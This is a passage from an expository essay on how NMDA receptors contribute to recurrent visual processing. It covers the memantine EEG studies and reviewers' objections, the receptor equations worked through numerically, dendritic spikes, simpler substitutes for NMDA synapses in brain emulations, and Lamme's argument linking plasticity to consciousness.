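| Kanizsa illusion | Improved (p < .001, Bayes factor 102) | Improved when unmasked and relevant to the task (p = .002, Bayes factor 15.7) |

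Memantine made the illusion easier to decode, although it was predicted to make decoding harder. In the first experiment, decoding improved for the first target from 211 to 352 milliseconds after the figure appeared, well after the feedforward sweep. The drug's effect differed significantly among the three features (p = .011), so it was more than a general improvement in the recordings.

The volunteers detected the illusion equally well on memantine and on the placebo. This may be partly because the tasks left little room for change, since masked targets in the first experiment were very hard to detect and unmasked ones in both experiments were very easy. Noorman and colleagues also suggest that decoding is more sensitive than behavior to a subtle drug effect.

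### Attention and the reviewers' objections

In the first experiment, memantine improved decoding of the illusion in the second target only when there was no mask and the target fell outside the attentional blink (p = .010). In the second experiment, it improved decoding only when there was no mask and the illusion was relevant to the task. One possible interpretation is that memantine acts only on what people attend to.

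But an effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even if it is equally large in both. To show that memantine's effect depends on attention, the researchers needed a significant interaction between the two, and neither experiment produced one. The interaction between memantine and masking was significant in the second experiment and fell just short in the first (p = .068). Even this interaction is hard to interpret, because masked figures produced so little illusion-related signal that memantine had little to improve.

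A reviewer of Noorman and colleagues' paper raised this problem, and the researchers weakened several of their claims. Their conclusion still describes the effects as "contingent upon the allocation of attention", which the results do not support without the missing interactions.

The same reviewer objected to "affects" in the title of the first version, *NMDA receptor antagonist memantine selectively affects recurrent processing during perceptual inference*, because "improves" would have revealed the surprising result. The final abstract states that decoding improved. The final title refers to a "causal role", which is accurate in that blocking the receptors changed the marker. It does not mean that blocking them impaired recurrent processing, which the monkey results had led researchers to expect.

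Another reviewer suggested that the decoding effect might have nothing to do with perception. EEG electrodes pick up the summed activity of many neurons, and memantine might change how that activity adds up at the scalp without changing what the neurons represent. Noorman and colleagues reply that in their earlier work these decoding scores closely followed what people could see. That makes the objection less likely to be right, but the scores did not follow behavior in this case.

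Reviewers also asked whether memantine might have changed learning by affecting synaptic plasticity. The researchers answer that the volunteers had already completed more than a thousand practice trials. They also divided the sessions into four parts and found no significant sign that memantine changed how performance developed. If the drug had improved learning, half of the men would have carried the benefit into a later placebo session, which would have reduced the difference between memantine and placebo.

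Another objection was that the classifiers might have detected the illusion better from the start, making them more likely to reveal a drug effect on it. In the training task of the first experiment, the researchers could decode contrast about as well as the illusion, so poor sensitivity does not explain why memantine left contrast decoding unchanged. Collinearity was harder to decode, so the experiments support a difference between recurrent and feedforward processing more strongly than one between feedback and horizontal connections. The weak improvement for collinearity in the second experiment fits this reading.

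Noorman, Fahrenfort and colleagues again found that memantine improved decoding of the illusion, this time in 30 men (*Effects of expectation, attention, and NMDA receptor blockade on feedforward and feedback processing*, 2026). Unexpected features were easier to decode than expected ones when people attended to them, but memantine did not change the effects of expectation or attention. This further weakens the idea that the drug's effect depends on attention. The second 2025 experiment also began with 30 men and varied how often each feature appeared, so the two papers may share recordings, and the 2026 result may not be a third independent replication.

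### Why might decoding have improved?

Memantine and ketamine both block NMDA channels, but they differ in which receptors they affect most and how long they block them. Each drug also acts on other kinds of receptors. Noorman and colleagues list dopamine D2 and serotonin 5-HT2 receptors for ketamine, and serotonin 5-HT3 and several acetylcholine receptors for memantine. Even selective NMDA blockers can differ in their effects. In monkey V1, APV and ifenprodil had opposite effects on the overall visual response, but both reduced figure-ground modulation, so they are not a precedent for a blocker that strengthens recurrent signals.

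Studies of hearing provide a closer precedent. Ketamine reduces the mismatch response to unexpected sounds, but several studies found that a single dose of memantine increases it.

The researchers' most specific explanation involves NMDA receptors outside synapses. Memantine acts strongly on these receptors, including those on inhibitory cells. Blocking them could reduce inhibition and raise acetylcholine, which in monkeys increases firing and makes it less variable. A steadier signal would be easier for a classifier to recognize, even if it carried no more information about the triangle.

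This account has some gaps. Memantine also blocks several types of acetylcholine receptor, so the extra acetylcholine might have less effect than usual. When Herrero and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors directly in monkey V1, attention no longer made firing less variable. For memantine to steady the signal in people, its indirect effects would have to outweigh any such loss.

Reduced inhibition alone also doesn't explain why memantine and ketamine seem to differ. Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the effect of NMDA receptors on network-level oscillations and information processing*, built a model network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and used it to interpret EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from people given either drug. They inferred that both drugs weakened NMDA transmission onto inhibitory neurons more than onto excitatory ones. If so, some other effect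 of the drugs must explain the difference.

Alternatively, the drugs may differ less than they seem to. Meuwese and colleagues measured how well people judged textures, while Noorman and colleagues measured how well a classifier could decode an EEG. Memantine did not improve perception of the triangle, and ketamine made perception more accurate in the contrast illusion and the rotating sphere. Giving both drugs to the same people, with the same figures and the same EEG measure, would show whether the drugs really differ.

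Noorman and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the receptors by predicting that the drug would make decoding worse, but it made decoding better. One can still say that NMDA receptors influence recurrent processing, because the drug changed the marker of feedback and not the marker of the feedforward sweep. But if either result counts as support for the hypothesis, the experiment tested only whether the drug acts selectively. It gives no support to the stronger claim that recurrent processing fails without these receptors.

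### The limits of drugs that reach the whole brain

A drug may affect performance on a visual task by acting outside the visual system. *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention*, a review, describes an experiment in which ketamine impaired people's voluntary shifts of attention but not their involuntary ones. Meuwese and colleagues asked people to look at one place and judge a texture elsewhere, so poor control of attention could explain some of their result. That explanation is less convincing for a stronger EEG signal, or for a weaker illusion in a monkey that still does the easy trials almost perfectly.

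The effect may also begin in inhibitory neurons rather than pyramidal cells. *The (Un)Conscious Mouse as a Model for Human Brain Functions*, a review of anesthesia, reports that inhibitory neurons are about ten times as sensitive to NMDA blockade as pyramidal cells. Low doses of ketamine would therefore act mainly on the inhibitory neurons. A reviewer of Noorman and colleagues' paper made the same general point, but noted that some of the evidence comes from the hippocampus.

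*Acute ketamine dysregulates task-related gamma-band oscillations in thalamo-cortical circuits in schizophrenia* reports that S-ketamine increased fast rhythms (63 to 80 Hz) over the visual cortex of 14 volunteers. The infusion, however, was more than three times as fast as the one Meuwese and colleagues used. In mice, *Contrasting roles for parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory neurons* reports that ketamine affects V1 responses through the NMDA receptors on parvalbumin cells.

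These experiments were based on the simple idea that a blocker would weaken feedback by reducing NMDA currents where feedback reaches pyramidal cells. If a low dose mainly reduces inhibition instead, it could strengthen some recurrent signals and weaken others. In the Chubb illusion, for example, the surround makes a patch look fainter by suppressing the response to it, so anything that reduces suppression should weaken the illusion. If the drugs do act mainly by reducing inhibition, an emulation with NMDA currents only in its excitatory neurons would fail to reproduce their effects, even if its feedback connections were accurate.

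At these doses, the drugs changed perception without abolishing it. People on ketamine could still do the texture task, though less well, and people on memantine saw the illusory triangle as reliably as before. As with the dreams under anesthetic doses of ketamine, this does not show that people can see consciously without NMDA receptors, because the drugs blocked only some of these receptors.

If a dose blocked a third of the NMDA channels at every synapse, the rest would still pass a slow, voltage-dependent current at two-thirds of its normal strength. Loops that amplify a signal might lose some of their gain but keep working. The experiment would show how sensitive vision is to the strength of the current, but not what would happen without it. For the same reason, a change in perception does not show that the receptor is indispensable. Lorazepam, for example, impairs figure detection through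 GABA-A receptors, but this doesn't show whether people could see if those receptors worked in some other way.

At higher doses, a drug would probably make a person too confused or unresponsive to describe anything before it blocked nearly all the NMDA receptors in visual cortex, partly because it also acts elsewhere in the brain.

If people still see when a partial block weakens their NMDA currents, an emulation whose NMDA currents were slightly too weak would probably not lose conscious vision for that reason alone, assuming that emulations can see consciously at all. It might see a weaker contrast illusion, or judge textures less well than the person it copied. Small errors in the strength of these currents would then make it a less accurate copy of that person. The low-dose studies don't show what would happen if a modeler removed the currents altogether.

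## What NMDA receptors compute, and what simpler models can replace

No drug that people can safely take blocks the NMDA current completely, but a modeler can set it to zero, or delete one of its properties and keep the others. Simulations can therefore show what the current contributes to a model neuron or a loop of model neurons, though the model may be wrong about the real cell.

### The two currents as equations

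Susin and Destexhe (2023), in *A Network Model of the Modulation of γ Oscillations by NMDA Receptors*, write the two currents in their standard form:

AMPA current = G_AMPA(t) × (V − E)

NMDA current = G_NMDA(t) × B(V) × (V − E)

V is the voltage of the receiving cell. E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current changes direction, and for both receptors it is 0 millivolts. A larger gap between V and E drives a larger current through the channel. G(t) is the conductance, which rises when glutamate arrives and then decays.

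Only the NMDA equation contains B(V), the fraction of channels that magnesium leaves unblocked. Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens derived the usual formula for it in 1990 from recordings of hippocampal neurons in culture:

B(V) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg]/3.57) × exp(−0.062 V))

Here [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimoles per liter, and V is in millivolts. Suppose [Mg] is 1, at the low end of the normal range, and a feedback signal releases the same amount of glutamate onto two neurons. One is at rest, at −70 millivolts. Feedforward input has already raised the other to −40 millivolts, about where the excitatory cells in Susin and Destexhe's model fire.

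For the resting cell, exp(4.34) is about 77. Dividing by 3.57 gives 21.5, so B is 1/22.5, or about 0.04. For the depolarized cell, exp(2.48) is about 12, and B is 0.23. Five times as many channels conduct in the depolarized cell, but each passes less current because the gap between V and E is 40 millivolts instead of 70. Multiplying B by the gap gives 3.1 for the resting cell and 9.2 for the depolarized cell. The same feedback signal therefore drives about three times as much current into a neuron that feedforward input has already excited as into one at rest. An AMPA current instead falls to 57 percent of its resting size.

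| Voltage of the cell | Fraction of NMDA channels unblocked | NMDA current (−70 mV = 1) | AMPA current (−70 mV = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −60 mV | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| −50 mV | 0.14 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| −40 mV | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| −30 mV | 0.36 | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| −20 mV | 0.51 | 3.3 | 0.29 |

The factor of three depends on the constant 0.062, which sets how steeply the block lifts as the cell depolarizes. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used 0.08 in their model of a rat neuron, which raises the factor to 5.6 if everything else stays the same. The constant may also differ between species, since the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the voltage dependence as steeper in human neurons than in rat neurons. A human emulation built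 with rat constants could therefore get the strength of the feedback noticeably wrong, even with the right equation.

AMPA and NMDA receptors also differ in how long their currents last. If a conductance decays with time constant τ, the fraction left after t milliseconds is exp(−t/τ). With a τ of 2 milliseconds for AMPA and 100 for NMDA, almost none of the AMPA current remains after 50 milliseconds, while 61 percent of the NMDA current does. Modelers disagree about the NMDA value. Beniaguev and colleagues use 70 milliseconds, which leaves 49 percent, and Susin and Destexhe use 200, which leaves 78 percent. A neuron that fires 20 times a second spikes about every 50 milliseconds, so with any of these values the NMDA current from one spike is still flowing when the next spike arrives.

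The long decay weakens the common claim that NMDA receptors contribute almost nothing to a resting cell. They pass very little current at any moment, but for a long time. Suppose a synapse had AMPA and NMDA receptors with the same peak conductance (magnesium aside) and the cell stayed at −70 millivolts. The charge through each type would be proportional to its conductance times its decay time, which is 1 × 2 for AMPA and 0.044 × 100 for NMDA, so the NMDA receptors would deliver about twice as much. In real synapses the AMPA conductance is often larger, which reduces or reverses the difference. Still, steady feedback through NMDA receptors could slowly depolarize a neuron that has no other input. This may partly explain why neurons in mouse V1 gave a figural response when Schnabel and colleagues covered their receptive fields with a plain gray disc.

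### NMDA spikes in dendrites

Between rest and about −27 millivolts, depolarization increases the NMDA current, which depolarizes the cell further. A thin dendritic branch needs little current to change its voltage, so a group of neighboring synapses can start this cycle there even when the cell body is quiet.

The simplest case is a patch of dendrite with two currents, a leak that pulls the voltage toward −70 millivolts and an NMDA current through receptors that have bound glutamate. With the constant 0.062, the voltage rises steeply but smoothly as more synapses become active. The patch settles at −60 millivolts when the NMDA conductance, measured without magnesium block, is 2.1 times the leak conductance, and at −40 millivolts when it is 3.3 times the leak conductance. An AMPA conductance would have to increase 4.5-fold to produce the same change.

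With the constant 0.08, the smooth rise becomes a jump. If the NMDA conductance is six times the leak, the patch can settle at about −59 millivolts or at about −20, depending on where it started. A brief extra input can push it from the lower voltage to the upper one, where it stays until enough glutamate has left the receptors. This is the simplest form of an NMDA spike. Real branches also have AMPA receptors and potassium channels, and they lose current to the rest of the cell, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism and can't be used to predict when a given branch will spike.

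An NMDA spike stays near the synapses that caused it, because channels without glutamate remain closed whatever the voltage. A dendritic branch therefore responds strongly when several neighboring inputs arrive within tens of milliseconds, but only weakly to a single input. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares such branches to logical AND gates that also filter by timing. The order of the inputs can also matter. When Beniaguev and colleagues modeled nine synapses on one branch of a neuron from mouse visual cortex, the voltage at the cell body depended on whether the synapses activated from the tip inward or from the trunk outward.

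Feedback to the far apical branches of layer 5 cells can reach the cell body through such spikes, but the worked example does not apply directly there. It assumes that feedforward input has depolarized the membrane where feedback arrives, but feedforward input tends to arrive near the cell body, and the voltage at the tip of the dendrite can be quite different. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes voltage imaging in the hippocampus that showed dendrites acting independently of the cell body. In a distant branch, the depolarization that frees the NMDA channels may come mostly from neighboring feedback synapses. The channels would then detect when several feedback inputs are active together. The comparison between feedback and feedforward input would happen later, where the dendrite's calcium spike interacts with the activity of the cell body. A model that gave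 each neuron a single voltage would miss this, even if it reproduced the NMDA equation perfectly.

### How hard a neuron is to copy

Beniaguev and colleagues measured how much these effects complicate a whole neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the touch-sensitive cortex of a rat, including its branches, ion channels and synapses across the entire dendritic tree. They fed it random patterns of input spikes and recorded its output. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond, and looked for the smallest network that predicted it well.

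An artificial network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and more layers let it combine inputs in more complicated ways. A network with one hidden unit was enough to reproduce a textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the NMDA conductance and left only AMPA receptors to carry excitation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

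| Simulated neuron | Network that matched it | Accuracy for spikes (AUC) | Variance in voltage explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 cell with AMPA and NMDA | 7 layers, 128 channels each | 0.9911 | 94.6% |
| Same cell with AMPA only | 1 hidden layer, 128 units | 0.9913 | 95.0% |

The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports five to eight layers for the full cell and the same single hidden layer for the cell without NMDA receptors.

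Without NMDA receptors, input to the far apical branches, where much of the feedback arrives, had almost no effect on when the model neuron fired. In the networks that copied this version of the cell, the weights for those synapses were essentially zero, even though the simulated dendrite still had its calcium channels and sometimes produced calcium spikes. With NMDA receptors, these synapses mattered, and the network summed their input over a longer window than input near the cell body.

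However, the model's AMPA synapses were all equally strong, wherever they were on the dendritic tree. If a modeler made the distant ones stronger, the apical branches might influence the cell without any NMDA current. The simulation shows the effect of deleting the NMDA receptors and changing nothing else, but it doesn't rule out that something else could replace them. Deleting the receptors also removed both the slow decay and the voltage dependence, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the cell hard to copy.

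Beniaguev and colleagues call their count of seven layers an upper bound, since a better kind of network might be smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model. It has a set of internal variables that each decay at their own rate, and a small network that mixes the inputs before they enter these variables. It matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had needed around 10 million. A version that first summed the inputs on each branch needed only about 8,000.

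So the earlier network needed many layers partly because its design was badly suited to the task. Its layers had no internal memory, so it had to reconstruct the recent past from the raw list of spikes. But Spieler and colleagues' simpler unit still needed roughly 10 to 20 internal variables, and its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the hidden layer that combined the inputs nonlinearly. Variables that decayed over about 25 milliseconds worked well enough, even though the simulated NMDA current decayed over 70 milliseconds. A substitute therefore needs some memory and some nonlinear mixing of inputs, but it can provide both without any component that corresponds to an NMDA channel.

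Later work extended the comparison to human cells. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, describes how Ido Aizenbud and colleagues turned the difficulty of copying a neuron into a standard measure. They fixed the size of the network and asked how well it could imitate each of 24 simulated neurons. A higher score on their index means a worse imitation, and so a more complex neuron:

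index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

*FCI neuron TCNs*, the study's dataset on Hugging Face, lists complexity scores of 0.19 to 0.25 for the 12 rat neurons and 0.31 to 0.43 for the 12 human ones. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), attributes the difference mainly to the larger, more branched dendrites of human cells and to the density and voltage dependence of their NMDA receptors. The labels on the published models describe the dendrites as passive, meaning they have no voltage-gated channels of their own. If the labels are correct, the synapses and the shape of the cell produced the complexity without calcium spikes.

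The logarithm exaggerates the practical gap between the species. A score of 0.43 corresponds to an AUC of 0.993, so a three-layer network could quite easily imitate even the most complex human neuron in the set. The cells were also simulations, and a real human neuron may have complications that the model omits.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) tests whether a neuron that is hard to imitate can also do useful computation. It uses a trained network as a stand-in for the detailed rat cell model, to find synaptic strengths and positions that make the model perform a task. The simulated cell learned to classify images and sounds. It also solved 10-bit parity, which is telling whether the number of active inputs out of ten is odd or even. A single unit that only adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold cannot do this. The cell performed markedly worse when NMDA-dependent and other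 voltage-dependent mechanisms were removed, or when its dendrites were collapsed. However, an algorithm chose the synapses, and a brain may never arrange them this way.

Some evidence suggests that neurons in working brains mostly don't use such abilities. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2026) fitted models to recordings from several brain regions and species. The models capture how a neuron's firing depends on each of the other neurons separately, with no assumptions about combinations of them. They are equivalent to the simplest artificial neurons, with one weight per input, and they explained most of the variability in activity.

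The two lines of work are compatible, because a cell may be capable of complicated responses but seldom produce them, or its nonlinear responses may average out across thousands of inputs. Lynn's result weakens the assumption that an emulation of ordinary brain activity needs every dendritic detail. But it is less clear evidence that simpler models can capture recurrent processing, because figure-ground modulation is a modest change in firing on top of a larger visual response. A model could explain most of the variability in V1 and still get the modulation wrong.

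### Loops between areas

The behavior of a single cell doesn't settle what happens when its output returns to it through other areas. A simple calculation shows why the speed of the synapse matters in a loop. Suppose that activity sent around the loop comes back at a fraction g of its original strength, and ignore the delays and the slowness of the cell membrane. After the stimulus ends, the activity fades with time constant

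τ / (1 − g)

where τ is the time constant of the synapse. With AMPA synapses of 2 milliseconds, activity that fades over 100 milliseconds requires g = 0.98. The loop would have to hold this value precisely, since 0.97 gives 67 milliseconds and 0.99 gives 200. An NMDA synapse with a τ of 100 milliseconds needs no help from the loop to last that long, and with g = 0.5 its activity lasts 200. Changing g to 0.51 then makes a difference of only 4 milliseconds. Fast synapses can support slow activity, but only in a finely tuned loop.

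Simulations of conscious access based on Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory use this difference. In that theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when its content reaches a network spanning much of the brain. *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008) describes this network as neurons with long-distance connections, especially dense in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, that suddenly broadcast signals across the whole brain. In Lamme's terms, these are the long loops of stage 4, so the simulations provide little evidence on whether local loops in visual cortex are enough for consciousness.

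In 2003, Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Jean-Pierre Changeux published an influential simulation that reproduced the attentional blink. It had a hierarchy of areas in which feedforward connections used fast AMPA receptors and long-range feedback used slow NMDA receptors. A first target that reached the upper areas started activity that sustained itself through feedback and temporarily kept a second target out of those areas, though the second target still produced an early feedforward response. The simulation predicted that people would either see the second target clearly or miss it, with few reports in between, and an experiment with volunteers found this pattern.

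Klatzmann and colleagues later built a much larger model from measured connections between areas of the macaque cortex (preprint 2022; *Cell Reports* 2025). When the model detected a stimulus, activity spread suddenly through a network of association areas and stayed there, which workspace theorists call ignition. In the model, AMPA receptors carried the signal quickly up the hierarchy, and NMDA receptors in the feedback pathways shaped and sustained the ignited state.

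If the feedback in such a model uses AMPA receptors instead of NMDA receptors, it loses the slow current that sustains ignition. With the same peak conductance, an AMPA current lasting 2 milliseconds delivers only about a twelfth of the charge that the NMDA current would deliver to a cell at −40 millivolts, and the feedback becomes too weak to sustain ignition. The modeler could strengthen the connections to restore the average current. Strong AMPA feedback might then hold the loop in its active state, because a nonlinear loop can have a stable active state without the exact tuning that the linear loop above needs.

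A feedback loop that relied on AMPA receptors alone would probably hold its activity less steadily than one with NMDA receptors. In Susin and Destexhe's network, inhibition decays over 7.5 milliseconds and AMPA excitation over 1.5, so a burst of feedback through AMPA receptors ends while the inhibition it provoked is still acting, and the loop may begin to oscillate or fall silent. The NMDA current outlasts the inhibition. It also saturates, because receptors that have already bound glutamate can't bind more, and this limits how far activity in a strong loop can grow. In their equations, each incoming spike activates about 63 percent of the receptors that are still inactive. Doubling an input's rate from 20 to 40 spikes per second raises the average activation only from about 0.78 to 0.88.

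In the workspace simulations, modelers chose to put NMDA receptors on feedback connections, so the simulations don't show that real feedback uses them. *Maintenance of delay-period activity in working memory task*, by contrast, models memory with AMPA and NMDA receptors inside each area and only AMPA receptors between areas. *Cholinergic Modulation Promotes Attentional Modulation in Primary Visual Cortex* simulates attention in V1 with NMDA receptors mainly on connections within the network, while input from higher areas arrives through AMPA receptors. This fits Herrero and colleagues' finding that attention still raised firing in V1 after they had blocked NMDA receptors. In these models the slow NMDA current acts within an area, where it can prolong or amplify a feedback signal that arrived quickly. The drug experiments in monkeys are also compatible with this arrangement.

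Klatzmann and colleagues derived a testable prediction from their model, that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors should be higher in sensory areas than in association areas, and measurements of receptor density in macaque cortex agreed with it. This need not conflict with the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which memory-related firing in prefrontal cortex depended much more on NMDA receptors than visual firing in V1 did, because the number of receptors alone doesn't determine how much a neuron depends on them. The NR2B receptors that matter in prefrontal cortex stay open longer, and neurons there may have little other input to keep them firing after the stimulus has gone.

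Losing NMDA current can also make a network more active. Susin and Destexhe simulated ketamine in a network of 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons by weakening NMDA synapses by about 73 percent on the excitatory cells and 80 percent on the inhibitory ones. The excitatory cells fired more, fast rhythms grew stronger, and the network responded more strongly to added input. This result depends on the assumption that the drug affects inhibitory cells more. It still shows that removing an excitatory current from an emulation need not make it less active, and that the outcome would depend on how much of the current each cell type originally had.

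### Four substitutes for the NMDA synapse

An emulation could use a simpler model of a feedback synapse than the equations, or replace the whole neuron with a learned model. The table applies four options to the worked example, in which the same feedback signal reaches a resting cell and a cell at −40 millivolts.

| Substitute | Current into depolarized cell, relative to resting cell | Current left after 50 ms | Property it loses |
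|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight | Equal | None | Duration and voltage dependence |
| Weight with slow decay | Equal | 61% | Voltage dependence |
| Slow, voltage-gated synapse on a cell with one voltage | 3 times | 61% | Interaction between neighbors on a branch |
| Learned black-box neuron | No separate current, but its output can show the same effect | No separate current, but its output can show the same effect | A distinct NMDA current and the state of the dendrites |

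The simplest emulations connect neurons with plain weights, which do better than the table suggests. A plain weight adds the same amount to both cells' input, but neurons turn input into firing nonlinearly. For example, a logistic unit fires with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is its total input. If x is −5, the unit is nearly silent, and feedback of +1 raises its probability of firing by about 0.01. If feedforward input has already raised x to −2, the same feedback adds 0.15. Feedback through a plain weight can therefore boost active neurons while having little effect on silent ones, which is the effect people usually attribute to the NMDA receptor.

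Using a plain weight here loses selectivity. The threshold applies to all of the cell's inputs alike, so feedforward signals amplify feedback just as feedback amplifies them, and strong feedback alone can make a silent cell fire. A plain weight also doesn't make a signal last. Loops can provide some duration, as Spieler and colleagues suggest when they note that long timescales can emerge from network dynamics, but only if the loop's gain is right.

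Giving the weight a slow decay removes most of that difficulty but creates another. Suppose the image disappears and the depolarized cell falls back to −70 millivolts within 50 milliseconds. Magnesium returns to the NMDA channels, and the current, on the scale where it began at 9.2, is now 1.9. It would have been 5.6 if the cell had stayed at −40 millivolts. With the slowly decaying weight, 61 percent of the current continues whatever the cell's voltage. Voltage dependence weakens the feedback once the cell is no longer depolarized. Without it, the feedback loops would tend to prolong activity that the brain would have cut short. A modeler might compensate with stronger inhibition, but that could disturb other activity in the model.

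The slow, voltage-gated synapse reproduces the worked example exactly, because it is the same equation. Susin and Destexhe's simulation of ketamine shows how much this synapse can do in cells without dendrites. But in a cell with one voltage, five feedback signals on the same branch have the same effect as five on different branches, and there are no NMDA spikes. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes measuring a neuron's complexity by the number of NMDA spikes it can produce independently and simultaneously. A cell with one voltage can score at most one on that measure. Adding a few compartments, at least one for the apical branches and one for the cell body, would recover part of what is lost by using a single voltage.

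A learned neuron model reproduces the effects of the branches without simulating them. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) does this for part of the neuron, keeping an ordinary equation for the cell body and training a small network to supply the current that the dendrites would have sent. The hybrid closely matched the voltage at the cell body of a fully detailed hippocampal neuron. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) trained artificial networks to replace detailed neurons in whole circuits, using much less computation.

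A network trained to imitate a neuron could behave correctly in every loop of the emulation without any part identifiable as an NMDA receptor. But it has no NMDA current to reduce, so a modeler who wanted to simulate ketamine would have to retrain it on a neuron with blocked receptors. It also reproduces the errors of the detailed model it was trained on. Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network coped well with input unlike its training data, but in a functioning loop, a neuron's input depends on its own earlier output, so small errors could accumulate.

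The larger loss is of detail inside the cell, because a network trained to predict the voltage and spikes of the cell body need not represent the voltage of a particular branch or the calcium that enters there. If dendrites act independently of the cell body, as the hippocampal imaging suggests, two neurons could give the same output for a while despite being in different internal states. Their outputs would differ later, once calcium had changed some synapses in one but not the other.

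For activity over a few hundred milliseconds, with fixed synapses, the learned neuron and the voltage-gated synapse with a few compartments are probably both adequate substitutes, though whether reproducing the activity is enough for consciousness is a separate question. The plain weight is harder to judge, because the existing drug results would not show whether it fails. Roelfsema and colleagues found that NMDA blockers reduced figure-ground modulation and spared most of the visual response, but a model with plain weights can reproduce that result if its feedback connections are weakened. A better test would suddenly remove or move the figure and measure how quickly the extra firing stops in V1 and in each version of the model. The firing should stop too soon with plain weights, unless the loops are finely tuned, and should continue after the neurons have lost their input if the weights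 are slow but lack voltage dependence.

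## Is synaptic plasticity part of conscious seeing or a result of it?

All the substitutes compared so far can run with fixed synaptic strengths. But Lamme's argument for recurrent processing relies partly on learning, and if learning is part of conscious seeing, an emulation with fixed strengths would be seriously incomplete.

### Lamme's argument from learning

The argument relies on a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, that a synapse becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Lamme stated most of the argument in 2006 and made the role of the NMDA receptor more explicit in 2010 and 2015. With the receptor included, it runs as follows:

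1. Recurrent processing keeps connected neurons in higher and lower visual areas active at the same time.
2. Their synapses then meet Hebb's condition.
3. NMDA channels at these synapses open and let in calcium, which changes the strength of the synapses.
4. Such changes are the basis of learning and memory.
5. The feedforward sweep does not meet Hebb's condition, so a stimulus that evokes only the sweep has no lasting effect.
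6. Recurrent processing is conscious processing, so "we need consciousness to learn".

Step 5 is the weakest. During the sweep, a V1 neuron fires within a few milliseconds after the cells that drive it, while the glutamate that opened its AMPA channels is still bound to its NMDA receptors. Recurrent processing keeps more neurons active together for longer, so it should cause more plasticity than the sweep, but this is a difference of degree.

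Lamme uses the argument against theories that place consciousness in the frontal lobes. Frontal neurons fire the same kind of spikes as neurons at the back of the brain, so he finds it hard to see why involving them would make as great a difference as learning does. A red surface looks red under different lamps, even though the wavelengths reaching the eye change. Lamme therefore predicts that if conscious processing drives learning, people should learn about the color they see rather than the wavelength, even when they cannot report what they learned.

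In 2015 Lamme added that the learning serves to speed up visual tasks the brain often has to solve. The brain builds dedicated connections for such a task, so that what once needed long recurrent exchanges becomes quick and unconscious. Conscious representations would therefore cause the learning that makes the task less dependent on consciousness. Lamme admitted that the link between consciousness and learning is controversial, because many experiments seem to show people learning from stimuli they cannot report.

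### Three ways to read the argument

Plasticity and experience could be related in at least three ways:

- On the constitutive reading, synaptic change is part of what experience is, so there is no experience without it.
- On the capacity reading, a system must be able to change its synapses to be conscious, even if none of them changes during a particular percept.
- On the consequence reading, recurrent processing is enough for experience and, in a brain, also causes synapses to change. Preventing the change would leave the experience as it was.

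Lamme's wording mostly fits the view that plasticity is a result of conscious seeing. He proposes to define consciousness as recurrent processing and writes that this processing "will trigger" plasticity, which makes the two separate events. The claim that we need consciousness to learn also fits this view, because it doesn't imply that we need to learn to be conscious.

Lamme's remark that recurrent processes may share an "inclination to induce synaptic plasticity" gives some support to the capacity reading. He also writes that plasticity helps to explain what consciousness "is or does", which leaves the choice open. Neither the 2006 nor the 2015 paper states the constitutive reading.

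However, Lamme's case against the frontal theories is weaker if plasticity is only a side effect of recurrence. Plasticity would then show that recurrent processing differs from the feedforward sweep, but not that the difference has anything to do with experience.

### Is plasticity fast enough?

Recurrent signals arise roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds after an image appears. Lasting changes in synapses are slower. In slices of hippocampus, where researchers have studied them most, a synapse usually takes seconds to show strengthening and longer to reach its full strength. Keeping the change for days requires the cell to make new proteins. If someone's synapses change because they saw a textured square, the change comes too late to explain how the square became visible.

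Calcium enters the cell almost as soon as the NMDA channels open, before any synapse has become stronger or weaker. Someone who thinks plasticity is part of conscious seeing could answer that plasticity begins with this calcium entry. The calcium signal might itself matter to experience, but the argument from learning gives no reason to think so.

Some kinds of plasticity do act within the duration of a single percept. A synapse that has just released transmitter has less left to release, so the next signals are weaker until the supply recovers. In a standard model of this short-term depression, each spike uses up a fraction U of the available supply, which then recovers toward its full level with time constant τ. If U is 0.5, τ is 800 milliseconds and the sending neuron fires every 50 milliseconds, the second spike has 53 percent of the effect of the first, and the third, 100 milliseconds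 after the first, has 31 percent.

Depression of this kind begins in the sending terminal and does not depend on the NMDA receptors of the receiving cell. It could still matter to RPT because it affects how long and how strongly signals travel around a loop, so a modeler would have good reason to include it. But the synapse recovers within seconds and no lasting record remains, so this depression doesn't support the idea that learning is part of experience.

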